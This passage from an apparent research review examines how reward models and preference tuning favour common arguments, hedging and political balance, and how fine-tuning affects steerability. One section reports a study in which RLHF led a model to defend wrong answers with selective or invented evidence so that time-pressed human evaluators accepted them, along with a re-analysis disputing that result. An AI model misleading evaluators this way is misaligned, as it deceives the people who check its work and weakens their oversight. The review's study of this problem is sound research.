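Kim and colleagues tested whether six evaluators prefer common arguments. Three were reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM were trained on general preference data, and the third was trained on preferences about creative writing. The other three evaluators used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. Under the MT-Bench method, it picked the better of two essays on criteria such as relevance, accuracy and depth. Under the WildBench method, it used a checklist written for each debate. For the last evaluator, it rated essays on the 15 dimensions in Wachsmuth and colleagues' scheme of argument quality.

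The researchers compared essays whose main argument appeared in another essay with essays whose main argument was unique. They did this separately for human essays and for essays that models wrote when asked for variety, using the 102 debates where each group had essays with shared arguments and essays with unique ones. A debate counted as favouring common arguments if the essays with shared arguments won most of its comparisons. In a second test, the evaluators compared a human essay with a default model essay that had an equivalent main argument, using 550 pairs from 140 debates.

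| Evaluator | Debates favouring shared arguments, human essays | Debates favouring shared arguments, model essays | Debates favouring the model's essay over a human one with the same main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 74.7% | 72.3% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 67.0% | 66.3% | 100% |
| MT-Bench method | 64.3% | 69.4% | 89.3% |
| WildBench method | 70.3% | 64.0% | 89.5% |
| Argument quality | 62.0% | 63.7% | 96.2% |
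| Creative writing | 59.3% (not significant) | 61.8% | 50.7% (not significant) |

All six evaluators favoured shared arguments in both groups, although the creative-writing model's preference on human essays could be due to chance. Five of the six also strongly favoured the model's essay when the main argument was the same.

The quality of the writing beyond the main argument doesn't fully explain why two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, prefer shared arguments. Better writers might also tend to choose more common positions, so Kim and colleagues had the reward models score only the extracted statement of each essay's main argument. Skywork still favoured shared arguments in 73.6% of debates for human writers and 82.0% for model writers, and ArmoRM did so in 68.4% and 63.4%.

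These percentages can't go into the amplification formula, because they are shares of debates, and a debate counts the same whether shared arguments won 51% or 100% of its comparisons. If each debate had seven independent comparisons and a shared argument had a 62% chance of winning each one, shared arguments would win a majority in about 75% of debates, which is close to Skywork's result on human essays. The 62% couldn't go into the formula either, because it is a win rate, and the formula requires the size of the reward gap between two possible answers and the value of β in training.

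The results also don't show how training affected the five models that wrote the essays. Their developers may have used quite different reward models, and nobody in this study trained a model with any of the six evaluators. The experiment does show that widely used tools for scoring answers favour common arguments, so a developer who trains a model with such a tool probably risks making those arguments more frequent.

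### Are common arguments simply better?

When several people independently make the same argument, that is some evidence that it is good. A unique argument may also be unique because it strays from the question. In the debate on cleanliness, one contributor argued that strict rule-following in suburban life is futile because grace and peace come from accepting life's messiness. A judge scoring for relevance could reasonably mark this down. But in a debate on overcrowded national parks, only one of the four contributors proposed raising entrance fees to reduce crowding and pay for overdue maintenance. That proposal is specific and directly relevant, and none of the five models generated it even when asked for variety.

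The evaluator built to measure argument quality has one of the weaker preferences for common arguments, at 62.0% and 63.7%. If quality fully explained the preference, this evaluator should show it most clearly. The result fits the idea that some of the preference comes from familiarity, but it isn't strong evidence, because the evaluator is itself a model and may treat familiarity as a sign of quality. The evaluator also averages all 15 ratings into one score, so the results don't show whether essays with shared arguments answered objections better.

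A stronger test would compare answers of equal quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, come close to doing this. They propose that people who rate answers have a typicality bias, a tendency to favour text that is familiar and easy to predict. In psychological research, people tend to like what they have seen before, and to find text that is easy to process more truthful. The researchers express the bias as an extra term in the reward:

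r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log p_base(y)

Here r_true is the answer's true quality, and p_base is the probability that a base model gives that answer, a proxy for how typical it is. If α is above zero, raters favour the more typical of two equally good answers.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings, and found that raters tended to judge the more typical answer more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. When one answer was more typical than the other by one standard deviation, raters judged it more helpful in about 59% of cases.

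However, two equally correct answers can differ in quality. One may be clearer or more complete, and clear writing may also be easier for a base model to predict. In that case, raters' preference for clarity would show up in the analysis as a preference for typicality. On a contested question, there is also no correctness rating to hold constant.

Text can also be typical without making a common argument. *Verbalized Sampling* measures typicality as the average predictability of each token, so a rare objection in plain English could score as more typical than a popular slogan in odd wording. Kim and colleagues' experiment measures how common an argument is but doesn't control for quality. The HelpSteer analysis partly controls for quality, but it measures how predictable the text is. The two results agree in direction, but neither shows that people prefer a common argument to an equally good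 rare one.

If the bias does apply to arguments, its effect in training is simple to calculate. Putting the biased reward into the amplification formula gives

p_new(y) ∝ p_base(y)^γ × exp(β × r_true(y)), with γ = 1 + αβ

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Two equally good arguments that start at 60% and 40% end at 69% and 31% if γ is 2, and at 88% and 12% if γ is 5. A low temperature setting causes the same sharpening. This sharpening always favours the argument that was already more common, which an arbitrary preference among raters might not. The measured α of 0.57 can't be used directly to calculate γ, though, because the researchers estimated it from the average log-probability per token, and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

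The same bias shows up more weakly in other preference data. The researchers took 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets and measured how often a base model, with no preference tuning, gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Across five base models, the figure ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where chance is 50%. It was lowest for human judgements of summaries. One of the datasets contains GPT-4's preferences instead of people's, so the pattern doesn't only reflect human psychology. The researchers didn't match the answers for correctness in this test, so base models may have given the preferred answers higher probability because they were better.

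*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more data wouldn't remove a typicality bias, because a reward model that predicted raters perfectly would predict their bias too. But the same study found that trained models can be either less or more varied than the text they should match, depending on the model and the dataset. So a bias in the ratings isn't enough to predict whether a particular model will be too uniform or too varied.

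Zhang and colleagues also propose a way for users to get some of the variety back. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with the probability of each. In a test on continuing poems, the average diversity score was 11.4% when asking for one poem at a time, 18.3% for a list, and 21.9% for a list with probabilities, and quality hardly changed. Kim and colleagues asked for varied essays in one response, which is a list prompt without probabilities. Adding probabilities might recover more arguments, but nobody has tested this on contested questions. We can't infer what caused the narrowing from the method's success, because it could work equally well if the variety had disappeared in supervised fine-tuning.

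### Whose opinions do reward models reward?

Opinion surveys are another way to test whether reward models favour the mainstream. Reward models score answers rather than write them, so Elle had seven open models score every option for 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. She turned each model's scores into percentages and compared these with the answers of different groups of people.

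The overall match between reward models and people depended mostly on the model. On a second set of questions, taken from conversations with chatbots, the models' match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 is perfect. But the groups they matched best were largely the same. When groups were ranked by how closely each model matched them on the survey questions, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67. People from the American South and people with less formal education were among the best matched, while groups with more extreme political views were among the worst.

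The method could have produced that last result even if the reward models had no preference for mainstream views. If a reward model gives all the options similar scores, its percentages will be nearly equal, which is closer to a group whose members disagree with one another than to one whose members nearly all choose the same answer. People with strong political views probably agree with one another more often, so such a model would match them poorly even if it didn't penalise their opinions. Because the scale of the scores is arbitrary, nearly equal percentages may mean only that a model's scores run from 0 to 1 rather than from 0 to 30. The seven models also date from around 2023.

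In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using only the order of the scores. They gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer. Some of the reward models had started as Llama and others as Gemma, Google's open model. The Gemma-based models' top ten answers included, on average, five words about relationships, such as "Love" and "Harmony", and none about individual achievement or independence. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 words about relationships and 2.33 about achievement or independence, including "Freedom" and "Opportunity". On the positive prompts, Llama-based models also ranked words about fairness and authority higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words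 about care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

The difference appears even between reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, so the data can't fully explain it. Christian and colleagues found the same difference between the Llama and Gemma base models before any preference tuning. When they trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference was surprisingly durable.

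This makes it harder to separate the preference-tuning explanation from the pretraining one. A reward model starts as a language model, so some of its preferences come from its own pretraining text. It may favour an argument partly because that argument is common in the text, even if the people who supplied the comparisons didn't favour it. A researcher who compared a model before and after preference tuning would then attribute the effect to preference tuning, although part of it began in the reward model's pretraining. However, Christian and colleagues tested single words, and a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" doesn't show how a reward model would judge two arguments about the minimum wage.

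Developers can reward answers that meet written criteria instead of relying on preferences that a reward model learned from data. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) compares reward models built from written criteria with conventional ones on tests that include political values. The two kinds generally differed more in how they ranked answers than the conventional models differed from one another. So the choice of reward model can change which political answers a model learns to give.

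### Does anything reward hedging?

None of these experiments compares a hedged argument with a firm version of the same argument. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who also had evaluators compare single claims instead of whole essays. When a human's and a model's main arguments were equivalent, the reward model Skywork preferred the model's version in 84.3% of debates, and in 78% after the researchers paraphrased the human claims. Since the two claims make the same point, Skywork must be responding to something else, which could be the qualifications that models often add, completeness, or smoother wording.

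Other evidence suggests that raters like confidence. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier findings that raters often approve flawed answers because the answers sound assertive or are long. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference tuning with a reward model.) If raters' liking for confidence were the main influence, preference tuning should make models hedge less.

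Pooling raters who disagree could have the opposite effect. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) reports a large American study in which people with opposing views judged models' answers on divisive political issues. Balanced answers lost less than 10% in approval compared with answers written for one side. As an invented example, suppose a one-sided answer wins 70% approval from people who agree with it and 40% from people who don't, while a balanced answer wins 63% from both. With equal numbers on each side, the one-sided answer averages 55%, so preference tuning could favour the balanced answer even if every rater prefers their own side's answer. The amplification formula would then turn this 8-point lead into a much larger difference in what the model writes.

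This mechanism rewards answers that few people dislike. An answer can do this by making the best case for each side, or by being too general to object to. In the study, average approval for an answer rarely exceeded 70% on either side. The study measured approval, not depth, so it can't show which kind of balance people approved of.

When Kim and colleagues asked models for varied essays on two-sided debates, the share supporting the proposition fell to 49.6%, almost exactly the human figure. But only 66.4% of those essays took a strong stance, compared with 76.1% of human ones. The models therefore still hedged more, even when they argued for each side about as often as people do. A habit of qualifying claims would explain this better than an attempt to balance the two sides. The study didn't include base models, so the source of the habit remains unknown.

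### Rewarding balance on purpose

A company may also deliberately train a model for political balance, and the effect on depth will depend on what the company rewards. On the minimum wage, a plain list of advantages and drawbacks would be enough if the company rewarded neutral wording and equal space. Rewarding the strongest case on each side would require more, because the strongest case for a higher minimum wage has to answer the objection that employers will cut jobs.

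*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores answers for helpfulness as well as balance, because a model trained for balance alone could learn to say nothing of substance. A model judge reads each answer alongside a left-wing and a right-wing reference answer and places it between them on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is balanced. The judge also gives a helpfulness score from 0 to 2, which depends on whether the answer addresses the request and reaches a real conclusion. The paper describes this score as a guard against "shallow or fence-sitting responses".

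The safeguard shows that one training goal can include both political balance and a clear verdict, but it doesn't require an answer to address the best objection to its conclusion. A response could engage with the question, reach a moderate verdict and sit exactly between the two reference answers while omitting the most serious problem with that verdict. Political balance also offers little protection on questions that don't divide left from right. Alice's dilemma, for example, is an objection to approval voting whatever one's politics, so it can't be placed on a left-to-right scale.

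Current assistants haven't fully achieved balance on that scale, either. In the American study, the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's received clearly less approval than some other answers did. So even if developers want balance, a model's default answers aren't a reliable guide to what they intended.

### Do raters reward arguments that only sound right?

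Preference tuning could make arguments shallow without favouring any position, if raters can't tell a sound argument from one that merely seems convincing. Wen and colleagues tested this on questions with correct answers. They gave a version of Llama 2 a long story and a question with two possible answers, and had it choose one and argue for it. They tuned it with two reward models, one trained on judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from a public chatbot site. In a third experiment, a model wrote programs, and its reward depended on whether they passed the two easiest tests.

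People then judged the models' work under time pressure, with three minutes for each answer about a story and ten for each program. Tuning raised the share of outputs that they accepted as correct by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, while the share that really was correct barely changed. The evaluators also became worse at spotting errors:

| Experiment | Wrong outputs accepted before tuning | Wrong outputs accepted after tuning |
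|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After tuning, the model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtle errors about cause and effect. If this happened in ordinary preference tuning, it would help explain how models can be both persuasive and shallow.

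*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later ICLR blog post by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, attributes much of the result to bugs in the code. During training, the program cut the stories so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the right answer. The reward models never saw the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. When the three reran the original set-up, the tuned model chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

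They corrected these problems and repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both the model and the reward model the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and let the model reason before answering. Tuning now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% in the original experiment. When they brought back the shortened stories and kept the newer model, accuracy fell to near chance, but the original pattern of accuracy falling as reward rose didn't return. The missing text explains most of the lost accuracy, but something else, perhaps the older model, also contributed to the original result.

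The ICLR Blogposts re-analysis reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the tests with people. In the programming experiment, the code also cut off about a third of the problems, but nobody has shown what happens when this is corrected. The original study's first author told the re-analysts that hiding the story from the reward model was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. The re-analysts reply that those judges had other help, and that the paper doesn't mention the choice. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only whether the experiment they reran shows that incentive at work in normal training.

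The flawed version of the experiment may be more relevant to contested questions. Its reward model did not have the story, so it could not check whether an answer was right. Similarly, no reward model can check an answer about the ethics of abortion or the best voting system against a key. The corrected experiment shows that tuning can improve accuracy when the reward model has the information it needs to check the answer. That is reassuring for questions whose answers are in a text, but weaker evidence about other questions.

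The comparison is limited because an evaluator can still check parts of an argument about approval voting, such as the count of 100 votes, whether the answer mentions tactical voting, and whether the reply meets the objection. A reward model that checked these things would favour deeper arguments even without knowing which voting system is best. But it would have to judge whether a reply meets an objection, and the six evaluators' preferences don't show that they can do this.

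## Can a tuned model still argue for a view it was trained away from?

If an assistant doesn't mention Alice's dilemma, a user may still be able to get it by asking, or training may have damaged the model's ability to describe it. Dierking and colleagues test these possibilities separately. They call a default collapsed if the model nearly always expresses one perspective unless the prompt calls for another. That can be harmless. For example, an assistant that usually suggests recipes with meat still serves vegans well if it switches once they say what they eat. A model has lost steerability if it keeps expressing its usual view even when the user asks for a different one.

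Kim and colleagues recovered many missing arguments by asking models for variety, so current models have kept at least part of this ability. But the researchers tested only finished models, so they couldn't tell how training had affected it. Dierking and colleagues trained models themselves and measured the ability during training.

### One question, three tests

The questions come from *CDEval* (2023), a set of 2,953 short everyday dilemmas that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. They cover six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's theory of how cultures differ, such as individual choice versus loyalty to the group. Each question has two reasonable answers, one for each end of its dimension.

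One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, a choice between predictability and comfort with uncertainty. To train a model toward predictability, the researchers fine-tune it on 254 questions about this same trade-off, always marking the answer that favors predictability as correct. The model goes through the set three times, with the answers in both orders. The researchers then test it on questions kept out of training, including all those about work and family.

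The trip question would appear in three forms:

- Default: the model chooses between the two plans, and the prompt states no viewpoint.
- Steering: the prompt gives a principle, such as being comfortable with uncertainty, and insists that the model follow it even against its own preference. A separate prompt gives the opposite principle.
- Recognition: the model says which plan better fits a stated principle, whatever it would choose itself.

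The question counts as steerable only if the model picks the open itinerary under one principle and the detailed plan under the other. A model that picks the detailed plan both times fails, even though it obeyed one of the instructions. The same rule applies to recognition. Because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, the researchers average the probabilities over both orders.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini in this way, training a separate copy of each model for each side of each dimension, for a total of 12 copies per model.

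### The default changes quickly

The table gives the averages for Llama's 12 copies. The last row describes a repair that the researchers tried afterwards.

| Llama-3.1 | Chooses the trained side by default | Follows both principles | Recognises both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After training toward one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

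The default starts at 50% because the copies are trained in opposite directions, which cancels out any initial leaning. It shifted almost completely to the trained side early in the first pass through the questions. Steerability fell to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 updates, then nearly disappeared. The results were about the same for work and family, so the model had learned a general preference rather than a list of answers.

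Preference tuning can produce the same default with much less loss of steerability. Dierking and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimization and varied β, which sets how freely the model may depart from its starting point. The model's default became almost entirely one-sided at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% at the lowest β (0.5) and fell below 25% at the highest (20). Two models can therefore look equally one-sided in ordinary use even though only one can still argue the other side on request.

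For Llama, the researchers trained reward models and simulated disagreement among raters by reversing the preferred answer on some training questions. With a quarter of the answers reversed and the strongest pressure, the tuned model chose the majority's side by default in 93% of cases, about as often as with unanimous raters (92%). The reward model had learned the majority's preference and applied it to nearly every question. With 45% reversed, the figure was 70%. A clear majority can therefore have as much effect as unanimity, as we would expect from the amplification formula, but a narrow majority had less effect here.

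These reward-model results are less reliable than the others. The test measures the probabilities of the letters A and B, and in most of these runs the tuned model put less than 40% of its probability on the two letters together. Some of the fine-tuned copies have the same problem, but the six that kept at least 80% on the letters lost just as much steerability.

### Can't or won't?

Dierking and colleagues call it a "won't" failure when a model recognises which plan fits a principle but chooses the other one, and a "can't" failure when it doesn't recognise the fitting plan. By the end of fine-tuning, Llama recognised both sides on 11% of questions and followed both on 0.9%, so "won't" failures can account for only about a tenth of its failures.

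The researchers then trained the collapsed copies only to match answers to principles. Although the copies were never told to act on a principle, steerability returned to 95%. The trained default mostly survived, but it weakened a lot in one copy, which chose its trained side only 35% of the time. A developer might therefore be able to keep a chosen default and still restore the other view for users who ask for it.

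It is less clear that the collapsed models had lost their grasp of the other view. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, and Dierking and colleagues accept that some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks. The low recognition scores may also have a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning rewarded the same kind of answer more than a thousand times, so the model may have learned to choose that kind of answer whenever it sees two such options, whatever the question. Such a model would fail the recognition test even if it could explain the other view.

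The models' written answers support this explanation. The researchers removed the two options, asked for a few sentences from a stated viewpoint, and had GPT-5.6-Luna rate the position from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 fully takes the requested side. Llama averaged 6.28 before training. After 1,314 updates, it averaged 4.89 when told to argue against its training. In multiple choice, the same checkpoints followed both principles on only 0.7% of questions. They almost always chose the trained answer, but the sentences they wrote still leaned toward the side they were told to argue.

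The models had become worse at writing for the other side, though. The final models averaged 5.12 when writing against their training and 6.59 when writing in line with it. GPT-4.1 mini stayed highly steerable in writing for most of its training and declined only at the last two checkpoints. People mostly ask assistants for text rather than multiple-choice answers, so the multiple-choice figures probably overstate how much steerability a user would lose.

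In the reward-model runs, the writing results also complicate the claim that stronger pressure does more damage. The default moved further as β rose, but the final models were less steerable in writing at a β of 10 (4.31) than at 1,000 (5.38). Length of training mattered more than β. About a third of the answers at both β settings were malformed and excluded from the comparison.

### Politics, and what the scores leave out

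Everyday dilemmas differ somewhat from contested questions. Dierking and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with 719 political questions from Pew surveys, on which majorities of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans took opposing positions. Llama initially took the liberal position on 82% of the held-out questions. It followed both groups' positions on 46% and recognised both on only 13%.

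After the model was trained toward one group, it took that group's position by default 93% of the time. Its steerability fell to 31%, but its recognition rose to 33%. Both abilities had fallen on the cultural questions, but since recognition rose here, recognition alone can't explain the drop in steerability. As before, training on recognition improved both, this time to about 65%.

None of these scores measures depth. The judge was told to rate the position an answer takes and to accept any real attempt at the question, "however badly argued", so a shallow answer could score as high as a deep one.

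The researchers also made the training one-sided on purpose, to isolate its effect. A company trains an assistant on many kinds of task and may reward balance. The experiment shows that training can damage a model's ability to argue for the other side, but we can't use it to estimate how much damage training has done to a commercial assistant.

### Setting a target for viewpoints

Dierking and colleagues propose that developers decide how often each viewpoint should appear and penalise the model for missing that target. In theory, the best model under this rule gives viewpoint s the share

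p_new(s) ∝ p_tuned(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α, with α = β / (β + η)

where p_tuned is the viewpoint's share after ordinary preference tuning and q is its target share. A smaller η makes the target stricter.

In the earlier example, preference tuning with a β of 10 raised a familiar argument from 60% to 92% of answers. Suppose the familiar and unusual arguments express two viewpoints, and the developer wants each to appear half the time. If η is 10, then α is 0.5, and the odds for the familiar argument fall from 11 to the square root of 11, or about 3.3, which gives it a 77% share. If η is 1, the share is 55%, and it would stay at about that level even if β were raised further, whereas in ordinary tuning it would move toward 100%.

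The rule changes how often each viewpoint appears, but not the mix of answers within a viewpoint, which still comes from ordinary tuning. If the reward model gives higher scores to slogans, the tuned model will produce slogans for both sides in the proportions the developer chose.

The practical version, called stance-distribution matching, is looser. One model judge identifies which prompts involve a given dimension, and another rates the stance of each answer. The method then pools the ratings from all these prompts and compares them with the target. A model could match an even split by always defending detailed plans for trips and always defending flexibility about careers, so someone who asked about trips would get the same view every time.

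The researchers ran the training twice on a version of Llama 3, each time rewarding one side of one dimension and setting a target for another. In the first run, the rewarded side, competitive achievement, rose from 43% to 97% of default choices. Answers about hierarchy moved closer to their target, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence falling from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second run, the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because neutral answers became rarer. The target didn't include neutral answers, so a developer who wanted balanced ones would need a different target. The same judge guided the training and measured the result, and the researchers didn't test whether the models could still be steered.

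### Can the assistants people use take the other side?

Ordinary post-training seems to make models somewhat less steerable. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) finds that released instruction-tuned models adapt poorly to information in the prompt, for example when imitating a person based on a few of that person's answers. The paper's own training method usually brought models back to the level of their base models. Defending a view that the user has named is a different skill, and may be easier.

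Commercial assistants rarely refuse to defend a political view. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* reports refusal rates from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 10% for Grok 4.3, with Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro in between. Four of these five models wrote the default debate essays that Kim and colleagues found very similar, so unwillingness to take a side is a poor explanation for the similarity.

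When a user asked for only one side, the five models added hedges or counterarguments in 27% to 42% of their answers. This measure counts a stock "however, others disagree" the same as a serious objection followed by a reply.

A deployed model's stance can also shift without any instruction to argue a side. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models with politically loaded wording. Changing only the contested terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed models. The user's stated ideology shifted the answers more than any other biographical detail did. These models aren't stuck on one position, but a model that agrees with a conservative user may still be unable to make the conservative case well.

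Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, come closer to testing that. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 moral and opinion questions and kept the 145 on which every model gave the same answer when the question was reworded. The models then debated both sides. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates and more often sided with models defending their original answers. But when GPT-5 compared a model's arguments for each side of the same question, it rated the argument against the model's original answer higher, especially for clarity and relevance.

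Arguing against its usual answer didn't make a model's case look worse. The usual answer may have been more persuasive because it is often easier to defend, or because Claude 3.5 Haiku already leaned that way. An argument can also be clear and relevant without answering the strongest objection, and no person rated the arguments.

### Stating a view as its holders would

An ideological Turing test sets a higher standard. A person passes by describing an opponent's view so well that people who hold it accept the description as their own. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists passing this test as an aim for Claude, but its evaluation uses a measure that is easier to automate. A model receives two requests from opposite political sides, such as to write essays for and against the same policy, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement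 and strength of evidence.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of 1,350 pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. The conditions weren't quite equal, because the Claude models were asked in a system prompt to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

A high score requires equal treatment, so two equally shallow essays should pass. The score also depends on how much weight the grader gives to depth. Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs they both graded. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, some of their disagreements were over pairs in which both answers were helpful but one had deeper arguments or better evidence. Claude failed these pairs, while GPT-5 seems to have given such differences less weight.

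Nobody appears to have published an ideological Turing test of a language model with real believers as judges. The nearest human evidence is the complaints in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Even for answers written to be balanced, 45% of complaints mentioned one-sidedness and 45% mentioned oversimplification. Some people also objected that an answer had misrepresented an opposing view or attacked a weak version of it. Approval ratings can reveal such faults, but they don't test whether a model could have stated the view properly if asked.

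The test would be hard for people too. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Yeomans in which people often struggled to describe the other side's position fairly, even when rewarded for accuracy. They also had trouble noticing when a description was a straw man. A panel of people who don't hold a view could therefore pass a weak version of it that its holders would reject.

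## Can models tell a strong counterargument from a weak one?

A model that can argue for either side still has to judge which objections matter. If it judges badly, it may answer a weak objection and ignore a serious one, even if it has read widely and is willing to take a side. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested this judgment by comparing models' ratings of critiques with those of human experts, using the dataset that includes Alice's dilemma. The best models did much better than chance, but they agreed with the main expert less than the other experts did.

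### Rating a critique when nobody knows the answer

Cooper and colleagues rate critiques of a stated position rather than a model's verdict on it. Nobody can mark a verdict on utilitarianism, for example, as right or wrong, but people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on how much a critique weakens it.

Suppose someone defends utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much good they do overall. One critic raises the trolley problem, where people's moral judgements seem to depend on more than the consequences. Another points out that the theory struggles when infinite amounts of value are at stake. Supporters and opponents of utilitarianism can agree that the first objection is more central and the second is harder to dispute. They can also agree that the second hardly matters if the defender has limited her claim to finite cases.

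The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 positions, on topics from decision theory to politics. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, which announced an early release, the positions range from a single line to essays of many pages. Each critique receives seven scores between 0 and 1, and two of them do most of the work:

- Centrality is how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false.
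- Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims.

Suppose a position rests on two independent claims, each 50% likely, and either one would establish the conclusion, which is therefore 75% likely. If the first claim were false, the conclusion would be 50% likely, a loss of one third, so a critique of that claim alone has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique halves the claim's probability, the critique's strength is 0.5. Centrality times strength is 1/6, the share of the conclusion's original probability that the critique removes. Cooper and colleagues use only this product when they score models, because it is often unclear whether a critique makes a minor point well or a major point badly.

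The other scores cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant material ("dead weight"), whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and overall quality. For the overall score, raters start from the product and adjust it for things like insight and errors.

The rating rules penalize generic criticism. Writing that a position "doesn't engage with the nuanced complexities of the issue" counts as dead weight unless the critic names a complexity and explains why it matters. Reporting that most philosophers reject a view doesn't make a critique stronger. Well-known objections aren't marked down, so the ratings measure force rather than originality. They come closer to measuring depth than counts of distinct arguments or measures of persuasion do, but they cover only objections, and a deep argument also needs a reply.

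### A critique that only sounds right

Philosophers have long doubted that statements about what *is* the case can establish what *ought* to be. One position in the dataset claims to bridge this gap:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie has a moral obligation to marry Madeline.

The position is that both premises only describe facts, while the conclusion states an obligation. One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

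Premise 1 reports a belief about an obligation without asserting that the obligation exists. Someone who thinks Bertie may marry whomever he likes can accept premise 1, just as an atheist can accept that medieval monks believed in God. Premise 2 introduces the "ought", because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. Another critique in the dataset makes this point, and the same experts scored it between 0.95 and 1.

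Opus 4 stated the fact it needed when it wrote that premise 1 is grammatically descriptive because it describes what someone believes. But it then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and called this a well-known fallacy. Many attempts to derive an "ought" do hide one in a premise, so the model may have raised a familiar objection without checking whether it applied to this premise.

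The model was right that the argument fails, but it accepted a bad reason. A test that only checked whether the argument bridges the gap would have marked its answer correct. Cooper and colleagues list this among the model's largest errors but consider it a fairly typical kind of error, because the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that adding rated examples to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

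### How the 2025 models scored

The main test compares two critiques of the same position. If the model ranks them in the same order as the expert, its loss is zero. If it reverses them, its loss is the difference between the expert's two overall scores, and if it scores them equally, its loss is half that difference. Reversing the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument, which the main rater scored 0 and 1, would give a loss of 1, while reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 would give a loss of only 0.02. Cooper and colleagues averaged the losses over 856 pairs from 255 positions.

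| Judge | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

The margins of error are about 0.02 either way, so models with neighbouring scores may not really differ. Random ratings reverse about half the pairs, so a judge that reversed every pair would have about twice their error, or about 0.35. GPT-5's error of 0.080 is roughly 23% of that maximum, compared with 50% for random ratings, and does not mean that it reversed 8% of the pairs.

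Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and larger models better than smaller ones. The ranking shows no sign that training models to please users or to be safe has made more capable models worse judges, which Cooper and colleagues had feared might happen. But it can't rule out that such training holds back all the models, because the researchers didn't compare any model with an earlier checkpoint of itself.

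Models did less well at judging how good a critique was in absolute terms. The experts' overall scores averaged only slightly above 0.3, and only a few leading models had a lower squared error than a judge that gave every critique this average score. Squared error is a harsh measure because it heavily penalises confident mistakes. But writers also need absolute judgements, because to decide whether an objection requires an answer, they have to know whether it is a serious problem, not just whether it is more serious than another.

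### How far to trust the experts

All of these ranking errors are measured against one person's judgement. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and three colleagues each rated over 100. To compare people with models, the researchers used a second measure that covers all seven scores:

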